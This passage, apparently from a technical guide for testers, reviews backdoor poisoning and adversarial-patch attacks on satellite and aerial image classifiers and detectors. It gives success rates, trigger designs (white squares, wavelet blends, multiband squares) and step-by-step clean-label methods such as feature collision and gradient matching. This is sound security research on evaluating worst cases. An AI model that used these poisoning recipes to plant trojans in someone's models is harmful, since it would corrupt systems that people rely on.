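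Band 10, the cirrus band, is nearly useless for seeing a roof. It records light near 1,375 nm, and water vapour absorbs almost all sunlight at those wavelengths on its way down to the roof and back up to the satellite. The band is good for finding cirrus clouds, which are thin clouds of ice. They float above most of the vapour, so the sunlight they reflect reaches the satellite.

Sentinel Hub's *Sentinel-2 L2A* says the surface-reflectance product omits band 10 because it contains no "bottom of the atmosphere" information. Google's copy of the product has the same twelve bands. Water vapour also absorbs part of the light in band 9, at 945 nm. EODC's *Other Sentinel-2 Level-2 products* describes how the processing estimates the amount of vapour by comparing band 9 with a neighbouring band in a clear part of the spectrum, which only works because some light from the ground still reaches the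 sensor. Paint can therefore affect band 9, though only weakly and in 60 m pixels.

A rough calculation suggests that painting the ground would barely change a band 10 image. Suppose that one thousandth of the light gets through the air on the way down and back up, and that an attacker covers a 20 m square with a material that reflects 60% of the light instead of 20%. The square fills a ninth of a 60 m pixel, so the recorded reflectance changes by 40 × 0.001 ÷ 9, or about 0.004 percentage points. Sentinel-2 stores 12-bit values, so if its 4,096 levels covered the range from 0 to 100% evenly, one level would be 0.024 points, more than five times the change. The ground can show through where the air is very dry, for example on high mountains, but not in most inhabited places.

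A trojan whose trigger depends on band 10 therefore requires someone to edit the file. A tester concerned only with objects on the ground can ignore such triggers, and so can any project that trains on the surface-reflectance product, which omits the band. Projects that use all thirteen bands work with Level-1C data, which has not been atmospherically corrected and still contains band 10.

### Repeated passes over one place

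The satellites Sentinel-2A and 2B together return to a place every 5 days, according to the French data centre Theia, and one alone takes 10 days. They pass over it at about the same local time on each visit. An attacker can look up when the next image is due and predict the sun's position.

Repeated passes also give the defender a series of images. If a building disappears from the classifier's output in June and comes back in July, an analyst can look at what else changed on that roof. If someone puts down a tarpaulin for a week, the defender still has dozens of clean images from the rest of the year. Repeated passes probably help the defender more than the attacker, but only if somebody compares images from different dates, so they don't help a project that classifies a single image.

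Czaja and colleagues tested how well one evasion patch works across several views of the same place. They selected 66 places from Functional Map of the World, a collection of satellite images with 63 classes of land use. Each place had at least eight usable images, all of which the classifier had labelled correctly. They left out images with strong tilt, heavy cloud or a low sun, so the conditions were easier than usual for an attacker.

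For each place, they computed a square of coloured cells, each 0.5 m wide, from either the first image alone or the first four. They then pasted the square into the centre of every image at the correct scale to try to make the classifier output one of four chosen classes, such as "hospital".

| Width of the square | Chosen label, one image used | Chosen label, four images used | Any wrong label, one image used | Any wrong label, four images used |
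|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 11.9% | 31.3% | 38.1% | 51.7% |
| 40 m | 15.5% | 44.5% | 43.2% | 61.5% |
| 50 m | 19.2% | 53.1% | 50.8% | 67.3% |

The improvement with four images may not mean that the squares worked on new images, because the rates cover whole sequences, including the images from which the researchers computed the square. With eight images per place, a square that worked only on the images used to compute it would score 50% if computed from four images and 12.5% if computed from one. The measured rates for the chosen label are close to these figures. In one example, a square fooled the classifier on one image of a helipad but failed on another that looked almost the same.

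The rates for any wrong label are harder to explain this way, but an opaque square 50 m wide may cover the building the classifier is supposed to recognise, and Czaja and colleagues did not report results for a plain square of the same size. The whole experiment was also digital.

A trojan may work more reliably on images from different dates if the poisoned tiles also come from several dates, because the model then learns how the trigger's appearance varies.

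### Printed patterns filmed from 40 and 60 metres

Researchers have printed patterns, put them on or near real cars and filmed them from above. These trials were all evasion attacks, so they show what survives printing and photography but did not test whether a model would learn a trojan from the patterns. The patterns also relied on computed textures, and a plain single-colour trigger may tolerate more blurring.

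Du and colleagues attacked YOLOv3, a widely used object detector, after training it further on overhead images of cars. The detector gives each candidate box an objectness score between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely the box is to contain an object. Software then discards boxes that score below a threshold such as 0.5, so an attacker can hide a car from the detector by pushing its score below that threshold.

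They tried two designs. The roof design was a single panel about the size of an A0 poster. The surrounding design was three strips on the ground, each 3.2 m long and 20 cm wide, which left one side open so that a driver could park between them.

To compute a pattern, the researchers pasted it onto the cars in a set of images and repeatedly changed its colours to lower a loss with three parts:

- The highest objectness score anywhere in the image.
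- A printability term, which adds up how far each pixel's colour is from the nearest colour that a printer can produce. Its weight was 0.01.
- A smoothness term, which adds up the colour differences between neighbouring pixels. Its weight was 2.5.

At each step they also randomly varied the pattern's size, rotation, brightness and contrast and added noise, so the result would not depend on one exact appearance. The attacker knew everything about the detector and had images of the site taken from the same height, so this experiment is close to a best case for the attack.

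In digital tests on images of a street, the roof design lowered objectness by 71% on average and the surrounding design by 81%. Random patterns in the same positions lowered it by 29% and 22%. The researchers then printed the patterns on coated paper and filmed three cars from the tenth floor of a building (40 m) and from a drone (60 m). The table shows how much each car's mean objectness fell compared with film of the same car without a pattern.

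| Car and site | Roof, sun | Roof, shade | Roof, moving | Surrounding, sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, street, 40 m | 74.9% | 74.5% | 65.7% | 57.1% |
| White, street, 40 m | 71.5% | 80.3% | 71.4% | 25.2% |
| Grey, car park, 60 m | 49.1% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| White, car park, 60 m | 25.4% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Blue, car park, 60 m | not tested | 79.2% | not tested | not tested |

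A fall in objectness does not always hide the car from the detector. If the score starts at 0.9, a 75% fall brings it to about 0.23 and the detector no longer reports the car, but a 25.4% fall leaves it at 0.67 and the detector still does. The blue car's large fall is also partly misleading, because its score was already lower before it had a pattern.

The pattern worked less well on the grey and white cars at 60 m than at 40 m. Height may be the reason, but the site, the camera and the pattern changed too. The outdoor trial also didn't test a plain or random sheet. Random patterns had some effect in the digital tests, and in the car park images they lowered objectness by as much as 51%, so part of the outdoor effect may come from having any poster on the roof.

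In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) repeated the digital tests on the street scene with the same type of detector. The surrounding design again did best, reducing objectness by 85.51%, against 72.59% for the roof design and 67.43% for a version with strips on only two sides. The roof design did best outdoors, but the paper's outdoor figures are Du and colleagues' own measurements, which Woo and Lee reproduce with a citation. Shrestha and colleagues count the paper as independent evidence of a gap between digital and physical results, although its outdoor figures don't come from a second trial.

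The reversal therefore rests on two cars at one site. Woo and Lee's explanation is still plausible: strips on the ground have to lie in the right place relative to the car, while a panel on the roof moves with it. In a satellite image with 30 cm pixels, the strips would be less than one pixel wide, at 20 cm, so their pattern would blend with the asphalt on either side.

Woo and Lee also varied the weight of the smoothness term for the surrounding design. Without the term, the pattern lowered objectness by only 33%. Weights of 1 and 2.5 worked best, lowering it by around 80%. At a weight of 40, the pattern was nearly a single colour but still lowered objectness by 47%, more than twice as much as a random pattern. This was a digital test on one detector, but it suggests that an object can influence a model without fine texture, most of which would be lost in a blurred satellite image.

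Simulating weather while computing the pattern did not reliably help. When Woo and Lee added fog, rain, snow and changes of light to the images, the resulting patterns lowered objectness less. For the roof design, the reduction shrank from 73% to 54%. But the weather-trained patterns lowered mean average precision, a standard score for a detector's overall accuracy, more than the ordinary ones did. The detector scored 4.1% with the weather-trained roof pattern and 6.0% with the ordinary one. Woo and Lee conclude that simulated weather is unnecessary, which the objectness results support but the precision results do not. None of these results measures how well a printed pattern would work in real fog.

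### Trials in which the pattern failed

Hartnett and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, got the opposite result from Du and colleagues. They fixed printed patterns about 1.2 m wide to the roof of a Jeep, laid others beside its route, and filmed it from a drone in the Californian desert, mostly from 400 feet (122 m). They then ran four versions of the detector Faster R-CNN on the footage. The patterns should have produced false detections and hidden nearby objects, but the researchers found no frame in which any of them worked.

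In close-up phone photos of some of the printed sheets, the detector reported many objects that weren't there, so the printing was not the main problem. Digital versions also worked on images from the desert.

The printed patterns probably failed because they were too small. One set was 160 pixels wide and designed on satellite images with a ground sample distance of 30 cm, so each pattern would span 48 m on the ground. The printed sheets were about 40 times smaller. In a digital check on one image, shrinking either the pattern or its background to 89.5% of its original size removed the effect. Hartnett and colleagues had trained only one pattern to work at different sizes, and it did no better than the others.

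Du and colleagues, by contrast, scaled their pattern to its real size on the cars when they computed it. The desert trial is therefore good evidence that a pattern fails when it is designed at the wrong scale, but weak evidence about correctly scaled patterns. Anyone testing a physical trojan can make the same mistake by training on a 25-pixel square and then putting a 1 m sheet on a roof.

Shrestha and colleagues did take scale into account, and their results are still poor for the attacker. They simulated a nearly overhead view and tested a model that labels each pixel. The attack's success rate was 69.1% at the lower heights, where the 2 m pattern is about 47 to 75 pixels wide, and 3.6% at the upper heights, where it is about 23 to 28 pixels wide. In a 30 cm satellite image, the pattern would be less than a third as wide as it was at the upper heights.

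They also compared each pattern with an ordinary printed design of the same size, a control that Du and colleagues' outdoor trial lacked. Against four object detectors, the computed pattern's success rate was never more than 2.6 percentage points above the ordinary design's. Much of the apparent success of attacks on detectors may therefore come from putting any object on the roof.

For a physical test, they stuck printed patterns on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances scaled to match the simulated heights. The pattern succeeded in none of the 21 usable pairs of photographs. With so few pairs, the true success rate could still be as high as 13.3%. That is above the 12.1% predicted in simulation, so the test cannot show that printing weakened the pattern.

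Their printer measurements are useful for any physical trigger. When they printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours, the scanned colours were 46% less vivid on average. Restricting a pattern to printable colours did not consistently weaken it, and made it stronger against three of six pixel-labelling models. The duller colours of print therefore don't protect a model, but a tester should still use the trigger's colour as a camera records it, not the pure yellow of an image editor.

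### A benchmark with aircraft, and the missing satellite trial

The broadest comparison of detectors, *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (Lian, Mei and colleagues, 2022), was digital. It tested patterns computed to hide aircraft from ten detectors. The study measured average precision, which combines missed and false detections, and set each detector's score on clean images to 100%. When the patterns were computed for the detector under attack, the older YOLOv2 fell to 6% with the pattern on the aircraft and 21% with it beside the aircraft. The newer Swin Transformer fell to 74% and 58%. With random noise on the aircraft, YOLOv2 scored 94% and Swin Transformer 89%.

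An attacker may be able to hide an aircraft without touching it, but how well this works depends heavily on the detector. A trojan test on one type of network should therefore not be taken as evidence about another.

Lian and colleagues also compared patterns of 50 by 50 cells with patterns of 150 by 150. The difference was small in most cases, which fits the finding that fine texture is not essential. At 30 cm per pixel, a pattern with one pixel per cell would be 15 m wide with 50 cells per side and 45 m wide with 150. For the physical part of the study, the researchers pasted photographs of printed patterns into aerial images and used small-scale model aircraft.

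Yan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Background Attack Based on Visual Concealment for Remote Sensing Object Detection*, describe patterned backgrounds that blend in with the surrounding scene and report that they work both digitally and physically. If these results hold up, a defender cannot count on an analyst noticing the pattern.

None of these cameras was on a satellite. Du and colleagues filmed from 40 and 60 m, and concluded that printed patterns are a realistic threat to the analysis of satellite imagery. Imaging satellites orbit hundreds of kilometres up, so their images are taken through the whole atmosphere, and each pixel usually covers much more ground than one from a drone at those heights. No published trial appears to have used a satellite to photograph a physical object meant to fool a classifier. Shrestha and colleagues reviewed earlier physical tests in September 2026 and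 mention no such trial.

The first step of such a trial would not need a trojan. Testers could lay out tarpaulins of 2, 4, 6 and 10 m on open ground and on roofs, order 30 cm images taken on several dates, and run them through the project's own resizing software. They could then measure how many pixels of each tarpaulin remain and how much the colours vary, and use those measurements to build simulated triggers.

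## Measuring the worst case: an attacker who also relabels the images

A tester who has chosen a realistic trigger should first try it with the strongest attacker, a dirty-label attacker who can add the trigger to training tiles and also change their labels. This attacker can produce any poisoned training set that could come from a clean-label attacker, a label-only attacker, or one who only places objects on the ground. The success rate of the best dirty-label attack is therefore an upper bound for attacks under any of those restrictions.

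Later results are hard to interpret without this bound. If a yellow tarpaulin hides 92% of buildings when the attacker relabels the tiles and 30% when the labels stay true, losing control of the labels lowers the attack's success rate by 62 points. If the dirty-label attack had reached only 35%, the same 30% would mean that the model barely learns this trigger, perhaps because the tarpaulin is too small or looks too much like an ordinary roof.

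The bound applies to the best possible attack, but a tester runs only particular attacks. A tester who trains the model too briefly or picks a poor trigger will get a low rate and may mistake it for the worst case, so a low rate is a reason to test again with other settings.

### Running the test

Khan and Abusaqer followed the usual procedure of training a clean baseline, retraining the model separately with 5%, 10% and 20% of the training images poisoned, and testing each version with and without the trigger. They used one fixed random seed throughout, which lets others reproduce the numbers but does not show how much they would vary between training runs. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025), a study of trojan detection on everyday photographs, instead averages over ten attacked models for each attack.

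That study also uses the smallest poisoned share that still gives a success rate of about 90%, which makes the trojans harder to detect than those in older papers on defences. The main overhead studies instead fixed the share at 10% or 30%. A large share is a sensible starting point for a worst-case test, but it does not show how few false labels would have been enough. In a training set the size of the Shanghai one, an attack that works at a 0.5% share needs only 18 false labels, compared with 365 at 10%. A tester can find the smallest workable share by starting at 10% and halving it until the attack stops working.

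### A white square on land-use and road tiles

Brewer, Lin and Runfola published the first test of a trojan in satellite-image classifiers in 2022. The trigger was a white square 25 pixels wide in the corner of the image, and the attacker gave the altered images a false target label. They tested it on the Virginia road-quality tiles and on UC Merced, a public collection of 2,100 aerial images, 100 for each of 21 classes such as "beach", "runway" and "storage tanks". The UC Merced images are 256 pixels wide, so the square covers just under 1% of each.

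The success rate ranged from 0 to 100%. Brewer reports that it depended strongly on which classes the attacker combined and on features common in satellite images. Later accounts tend to leave out the low end of the range. Islam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Sub-Band Backdoor Attack in Remote Sensing Imagery*, describe the success rate simply as high, and Xu and colleagues write that the results show a serious threat. The failures also matter to a tester, because they mean that the result for one pair of classes is a poor guide to the result for another.

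One likely reason for the failures is that shapes like the white square trigger are common in overhead images. Flat roofs, mobile homes and storage tanks all appear as bright, compact shapes. If many clean images labelled "buildings" contain such shapes, a model that treats them as a sign of "forest" misclassifies those images, and training pushes it away from that rule. Clean images of open water don't contain similar shapes, so training on them doesn't weaken the trigger in the same way.

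Ordinary errors can also make some class pairs look more vulnerable than others. Brewer's best road model, with no trojan, labelled 80.0% of test tiles correctly, and 99.4% of its answers were either correct or one class away. It therefore confused neighbouring classes about 19% of the time but almost never confused "low" with "high". Even if a trigger had no effect, the measured rate of "middle" tiles labelled "high" would be well above zero, while the rate for "low" tiles would be close to zero.

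The number of available tiles also limits some attacks. Suppose an attacker wants bad roads to pass as good ones and puts the trigger only on tiles of bad roads. Because so few road tiles are labelled "low", this attacker can poison at most 1.3% of the original dataset. Poisoning 10% would require using tiles of better roads too, or adding copies.

### Blending a blurred picture into the tile

An annotator can easily spot a pure white square. Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform*, designed a trigger that is much harder to see. It is a faint, blurred picture spread over the whole tile. Their method has five steps:

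1. Decompose the tile with a wavelet transform, which splits an image into coarse coefficients (a small, blurred version of it) and detail coefficients (the edges and texture needed to restore the original). Applying the transform again to the coarse part gives a blurrier second level. Dräger and colleagues used two levels, so the coarse version of a 256-pixel tile is about 64 pixels wide.
2. Decompose a trigger picture in the same way.
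3. Blend the two sets of coarse coefficients, using the formula c′ = (1 − α)c + αt. Here c belongs to the tile, t belongs to the trigger picture, and α sets the trigger's strength. They chose α = 0.4.
4. Rebuild the tile from c′ and its own original details.
5. Shift the label to the next class, y′ = (y + 1) mod K, where K is the number of classes. The last class wraps round to the first.

A block of four pixels shows the effect. In the simplest wavelet, the coarse value of a block is its average, apart from a constant factor, and the details record how each pixel differs from that average. (Dräger and colleagues used a smoother wavelet.) Suppose the tile has a roof edge, with pixel values of 90 on the left and 110 on the right in both rows, and the trigger picture has 200 and 160 in the top row and 160 and 200 in the bottom row. The averages are 100 and 180, so the blended value is 0.6 ×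 100 + 0.4 × 180 = 132. Adding back the tile's own differences of −10 and +10 gives 122 on the left and 142 on the right, so the block is brighter but the difference across the edge is still 20.

Blending the pixels directly would give 134 and 130 in the top row and 118 and 146 in the bottom row. The roof edge would almost disappear from the top row, and the trigger picture's pattern would start to show.

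Every step before the relabelling is linear, so together they change the tile by α times the difference between the blurred trigger picture and the blurred tile. Each poisoned tile therefore moves 40% of the way towards the same blurred picture, and its edges stay in place.

Dräger and colleagues made two trigger pictures for each dataset. "Mixup", the average of ten images from ten classes, only slightly changes how a tile looks. "Mixcut", made of strips cut from ten images and joined together, leaves faint horizontal bands that a careful viewer can see. The team judged visibility from example images and did not test whether annotators would notice the triggers.

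The building classifier has two classes (K = 2), so the label shift would swap the two labels. The trigger would hide real buildings and also make the model report buildings on empty land. An attacker who only wants to hide buildings can poison only the tiles that contain them.

### Success rates on UC Merced and AID

Dräger and colleagues tested the attack on UC Merced and on AID, a collection of 10,000 Google Earth images in 30 classes. They trained on half of each collection and poisoned 30% of those images. They also tested Brewer's white square under the same conditions, including the label shift. The table gives the success rates for four types of network.

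| Network | UC Merced, white square | UC Merced, Mixup | UC Merced, Mixcut | AID, white square | AID, Mixup | AID, Mixcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 86.3% | 84.6% | 92.2% | 99.1% | 93.3% | 96.6% |
| ResNet18 | 45.1% | 73.3% | 88.8% | 93.6% | 96.2% | 97.6% |
| DenseNet121 | 45.4% | 66.6% | 87.7% | 99.6% | 95.0% | 98.1% |
| RegNetX-400MF | 45.2% | 75.0% | 88.7% | 97.8% | 93.9% | 96.6% |

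For these rates, Dräger and colleagues counted any wrong label as a success, even if it was not the next class in the list, so a poor classifier scores well above zero without any trojan. They also tested WaNet, an older attack that slightly warps each image, on four networks trained on AID. It counted as successful on 24% to 33% of triggered images, but the same networks mislabelled 22% to 32% of ordinary AID images. The two rates were within about 2 points of each other for each network, so the trigger had almost no effect.

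WaNet still lowered clean accuracy on AID by 17 to 22 points, probably because the networks could not distinguish warped images from ordinary ones, so the shifted labels acted as general poisoning. An easily recognised trigger reduces clean accuracy less because the network can learn the false labels separately from the true ones. Dräger and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied α. A stronger trigger raised both the success rate and clean accuracy.

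The white square's 45% on UC Merced also overstates the trigger's effect. Those three networks mislabelled 16% to 18% of clean images, so the trigger accounts for only about 28 to 30 points. Their clean accuracy was also 12 to 14 points below that of unpoisoned networks. A user with correctly labelled test images and a rough idea of what accuracy to expect would notice that gap. With Mixcut the gap was 2 to 3 points, so that attack is a much better example of a hidden trojan.

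For the wavelet results, Dräger and colleagues did not report how often an unpoisoned network mislabels the blended tiles, and a 40% blend may cause some errors by itself. The rates above 90% are probably too high for blending alone to explain.

Dräger and colleagues ran the Mixup attack on 16 networks. The choice of network had a large effect on UC Merced, where the attack's success rate ranged from 67% for DenseNet121 to 93% for ResNeXt50. On AID, the rate was between 93% and 98.5% for all 16. Testing only DenseNet121 on UC Merced would have underestimated the worst case on that dataset by 26 percentage points.

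The lower rates on UC Merced may come from its small size. Its training half has 1,050 images, so poisoning 30% of them gives 315 poisoned images, or about 15 for each of the 21 label shifts. AID has 1,500 poisoned images, or about 50 per shift. Every network also trained for 15 passes over the data in batches of 64, or about 250 weight updates on UC Merced and 1,200 on AID. The label shift is harder to learn than a single target label because the network has to recognise both the trigger and the true class. Some of the UC Merced networks may not have trained for long enough.

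Dräger and colleagues also blended the trigger pictures directly into the pixels, without wavelets, using the same α and ResNet18 on UC Merced. Mixup succeeded 71.3% of the time and Mixcut 91.2%, compared with 73.3% and 88.8% for the wavelet versions. The wavelet step therefore makes the trigger harder to see but not more effective.

The experiments also varied how blurred the trigger was. At level 5, where the coarse picture is only about 8 pixels wide, Mixup still succeeded on 96.5% of AID images, although clean accuracy fell to 80.3%. At level 10, where little more than overall colour and brightness remains, its success rate was 35%, and about 20 points of that were ordinary errors. So a network can learn a trigger with no fine detail, as long as some broad pattern remains. On UC Merced, however, the success rate had already fallen to 34% at level 5.

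### Small squares in thirteen bands

Islam and colleagues tested much smaller triggers on EuroSAT, a collection of 27,000 Sentinel-2 tiles. Each tile is 64 pixels wide, has 13 bands and belongs to one of ten classes. The trigger was a square of maximum-value pixels, between 2 and 10 pixels wide, in the bottom right corner. They put it on 10% of the training tiles from each class and labelled these tiles "River".

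First they placed the square in all 13 bands. For each trigger size they trained a simple network with four convolutional layers and a deeper one, ResNet-56. The attack success rate rounded to 100% in all 18 cases, even with the 2-pixel square, which covers 0.1% of the tile. The simple network's clean accuracy was 91% to 93%, compared with 93% without the trojan. ResNet-56's was 96% to 97%, compared with 96% without it.

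They then placed the square in only some of the bands. They chose these by feeding an unpoisoned model one band at a time, with the other twelve set to zero, and using a method called Score-CAM to map which parts of the image contributed most to the prediction "River". Six bands ranked as important: red, green, blue, two red-edge bands (just beyond visible red) and cirrus. The other seven ranked as less important.

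The cirrus band is a surprising choice for recognising rivers, because it hardly shows the ground. The ranking may reflect how the model behaves when most of its input is missing more than how it normally works. The choice of bands made no difference to the attack's success rate, which was 99% or 100% for both groups of bands and every trigger size. It mattered more for the defences that Islam and colleagues tried, most of which failed.

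They got the same 100% on three other collections. Two of them, Sat-4 and Sat-6, have four-band aerial tiles only 28 pixels wide, so the largest trigger covers 13% of the image. The third, So2Sat, is harder, with 17 classes, and the clean model labelled only 62% of its test tiles correctly. A weak classifier can still contain a trojan that works every time, because recognising a fixed bright square is far easier than telling types of neighbourhood apart.

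Every trigger size reached the maximum, so these experiments do not show where the attack begins to fail. A 2-pixel square and a 10-pixel square look equally dangerous at a 10% share, but one might need many more false labels than the other. Lowering the share, as in the detection study, would show whether they differ.

### How 0% and 100% fit together

Brewer's failures and Islam and colleagues' perfect scores do not contradict each other. The clearest evidence is Dräger and colleagues' repeat of the white-square test, which changed only the dataset and kept the trigger, training schedule and label rule the same. ResNet18's score rose from 45% on UC Merced to 94% on AID. The datasets differ in size, classes and sharpness, so the comparison does not isolate the cause, but it shows that the same trigger can look mediocre or nearly perfect depending on the images.

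Averaging also hides variation between label shifts. A rate of about 45% over 21 shifts could mean that every shift works about half the time, or that nine work perfectly and the other twelve hardly at all. Brewer's results make a mixture of strong and weak shifts more likely. Islam and colleagues used a single target class on each dataset. EuroSAT's ten classes allow 90 combinations of true class and false label, and a test that always aims at "River" covers nine of them.

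Their trigger was also easier to learn. It was a square at the maximum value in all 13 bands, always in the same corner, and almost nothing in a real Sentinel-2 tile looks like that, whereas many roofs look like a white square. Finally, their attacker does all the training, like the dishonest contractor in *BadNets*, so they can check clean accuracy and the attack's success rate before handing over the model, and can discard any failed attempt.

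The near-perfect rates are the better guide to the worst case, because an attacker who controls the labels can usually also choose the trigger, the target class and the share of data to poison, and will avoid combinations that don't work. The rates of zero are more relevant to an attacker with one fixed aim, such as hiding a particular kind of site, who must accept whatever pair of classes that involves.

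A tester should therefore measure each pair separately and take the highest rate as the worst case. The building classifier has two pairs, but UC Merced has 420. With about 50 test images per class, as in Dräger and colleagues' split, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so small differences between pairs may be due to chance.

### Which of these triggers could exist on the ground

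In all these experiments, the attacker edits the image files and assigns the false labels. The table compares the experiments' other assumptions, using the repeated version of the white-square test.

| Trigger | Poisoned share | False label | Who trains the model | Could it be a real object? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square, 25 pixels | 30% | Next class in the list | The user | Roughly, as a 7.5 m white sheet |
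| Wavelet blend | 30% | Next class in the list | The user | No, it changes the whole tile |
| Square in all 13 bands | 10% | "River" | The attacker | No, it includes the cirrus band |
| Square in six or seven bands | 10% | "River" | The attacker | Very unlikely |

The size in the first row applies to UC Merced, which has 30 cm pixels. AID's pixels range from 0.5 to 8 m, so the same square represents an object at least 12.5 m wide in the sharpest images and 200 m wide in the coarsest. The near-perfect rates for the white square on AID therefore include images where the object would be too large for anyone to lay out unnoticed. Even on UC Merced, a real sheet would not be pure white, have perfectly sharp edges or always lie in the same corner of the tile.

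Someone who supplies or processes the images could apply the wavelet blend far more easily than anyone on the ground could imitate it. The blend looks like the slight differences in colour and brightness that already exist between tiles from different dates and sensors. A project that lets an outside company colour-correct its images would have little reason to be suspicious of such a change.

The triggers in selected bands are hard to produce physically for a different reason. In the "important" group, the square has the maximum value in the red band (665 nm) and a red-edge band (740 nm), but keeps the original scene's value in the band between them (705 nm). The reflectance of most real surfaces changes gradually over such a narrow range of wavelengths. A material that reflects very strongly at 665 and 740 nm but reflects like farmland at 705 nm probably does not exist, and it would also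 have to be visible in the cirrus band.

These published rates are therefore upper bounds for an attacker who can edit files, and they are too high for one who has to work outdoors. A tester can get a tighter bound for a physical attacker by running the same dirty-label attack with a simulated tarpaulin that has realistic colours, blur and positions. If the model does not learn that trigger even with false labels, it is unlikely to learn it from correctly labelled images of a tarpaulin.

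### Background-matched triggers, segmentation and detectors

Hua, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Stealth Backdoor Attack for Remote Sensing Image Classification*, hide the trigger in the varied terrain of overhead images. They also add a small computed perturbation that pushes each triggered image towards the target class, and they report that the attack is effective and hard to notice. Because the perturbation is itself an evasion attack, only a comparison with a model without the trojan can show how much of that success comes from the trojan.

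Results for whole tiles do not carry over to models that label every pixel. Dräger and colleagues tried the same attacks on four segmentation networks, using aerial images of the German town of Vaihingen and satellite images of Zurich. The wavelet attack made 83% to 90% of pixels wrong, compared with 9% to 42% for the white square. The square's highest rate came from a network whose score on clean images had fallen from 82.5 to 52.6, so much of the damage did not come from the trigger. A square in one corner has to change the labels of pixels far away, while the wavelet attack alters the surroundings of every pixel. Abbasi and colleagues also describe low success rates for an early trojan aimed at the pixels of particular objects.

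With object detectors, an attacker can falsify the position of the box as well as the class label. In *OOBA*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) poison a detector's training data by either changing the class of a triggered object or moving its box to one side. Moving the box teaches the detector to report the wrong location whenever the trigger appears. The moved box also includes more background, which they say helps the detector learn the trigger on very small objects. On two public collections of overhead images, NWPU VHR-10 and DIOR, they report better results than earlier attacks.

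Small objects are especially vulnerable to shifted boxes. Testers commonly count a detection as correct if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes is at least half of the total area they cover. For a box of length w moved lengthwise by d pixels, that fraction is (w − d)/(w + d). If a box moves by 6 pixels, a car 15 pixels long scores 9/21, or 43%, and counts as missed, while a building 150 pixels long scores 144/156, or 92%, and counts as found. An analyst would still see a box beside the car, but software that counts vehicles inside a fenced compound could place the car outside the fence.

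## Testing an attacker who can change only images or only labels

A model learns mainly from its errors, so an attacker who cannot falsify labels has a much harder task. When a correctly labelled tile shows a yellow tarpaulin in an empty field, the bare ground is enough for the model to output "no building". The model makes almost no error on that tile, so training does little to link the tarpaulin to that output.

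### How much a true label weakens a trigger

A model with two features shows the size of the effect. Let s be 1 for a tile that looks empty and −1 for a tile that shows a building, and let t be 1 if the tile contains the tarpaulin and 0 if it does not. The model uses weights a and b to compute a score called the logit, z = as + bt, and converts it into a probability for "no building", p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Suppose that training on clean tiles has set a to 3 and left b at 0.

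For a tile labelled "no building", the loss is −log p. If the tile contains the tarpaulin, a training step raises b in proportion to 1 − p, which is the model's error on that tile.

| Tile with the tarpaulin | Label | Logit | p | Push on b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty field | "No building" (true) | 3 | 0.953 | 0.047 |
| Building | "No building" (false) | −3 | 0.047 | 0.953 |

The relabelled building pushes b upwards about twenty times as hard as the field does.

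The gap widens as training goes on. The tarpaulin hides a building only if b exceeds 3, because the building contributes −3. When b reaches 3, the error on the relabelled building is still 0.5, while the error on the field has shrunk to 0.0025. The number of small steps needed is proportional to the integral of 1/(1 − p) from b = 0 to b = 3. The integral is 3.95 for relabelled buildings and 386 for correctly labelled fields, so the attacker who uses correct labels needs about 98 times as many steps.

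Genuine tarpaulins on roofs make the attack even harder. Many damaged houses have them after a storm, and annotators correctly label those tiles "building". Each such tile lowers b in proportion to p. At b = 3, one tile offsets the increase from about 200 planted fields.

In a real network millions of weights change together, so these ratios explain the mechanism and do not predict a success rate.

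### Getting round the true label

Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) note in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* that attack methods designed for false labels fail when the labels are true. Attackers have responded by using stronger triggers, making the true content of the poisoned images harder for the network to use, or changing how the network represents those images internally.

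In an attack published in 2019, Turner, Tsipras and Madry altered images of the target class to make their true content harder for a network to classify, then added the trigger. Suppose that small pixel changes lower the field's logit from 3 to −1 in the two-feature model. The error then rises from 0.047 to 0.731, and a correctly labelled tile affects training almost as much as a relabelled one.

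The other route uses the network's internal features, the numbers it computes from an image just before the last layer picks a class. The attacker slightly changes the pixels of an empty-field tile until its internal features resemble those of a roof with a tarpaulin. An annotator still sees a field and labels it correctly. During training, the network learns to associate these features with "no building", so it can later misclassify a real roof with a tarpaulin, which produces similar features. The tarpaulin never has to appear in a training tile, so inspecting the tiles would not reveal it.

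Researchers call this feature collision. *Backdoors in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) traces it to Poison Frogs (Shafahi et al., 2018) and Bullseye Polytope (Aghakhani et al., 2021). Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash applied feature collision to hidden triggers in 2020.

Early clean-label attacks also required the attacker to know the whole training set. In *Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022), the attacker needs only images of the target class and unrelated public images, and computes a trigger that the network treats as typical of that class. In the published version, the poisoned images make up less than 0.05% of the training set, which would be one or two tiles in the Shanghai set. However, the trigger is a conspicuous patch, and a satellite image might blur away the detail that makes it work.

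### The Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attack

Dao, Doan and Wong (2026), in *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, kept the true labels and used an ordinary object as the trigger. Their attacker knows what type of network the victim uses, can view the training data and can slightly alter a few images of the target class, but cannot change labels or control the training. The victim starts from a network already trained on other images, as many overhead-imagery projects do, then trains either the last layer or the whole network on the new data.

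The tests of the attack used two collections of photographs. One has 12,675 ordinary photographs of 100 people, plus 9,790 of ten volunteers with objects such as sunglasses or a fake beard. The other has 14,081 photographs of 46 kinds of animal, plus 1,406 of cats with a tennis ball, a phone or a book. The animal task is closer to classifying overhead images, because the ball, phone or book can appear at any size and anywhere in the picture.

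The most successful version of the attack is called gradient matching. For the tennis ball, it works as follows:

1. The attacker photographs cats with tennis balls and computes the direction in which a network's weights would move if it trained on these photographs with the false label "koala".
2. The attacker takes 27 koala photographs from the training set and computes the direction in which they move the weights.
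3. The attacker changes the koala photographs' pixels, by no more than 16 of the 255 brightness levels, to bring the two directions as close together as possible.
4. The attacker retrains the network from time to time during this process, so that the changes still suit it at later stages of training.

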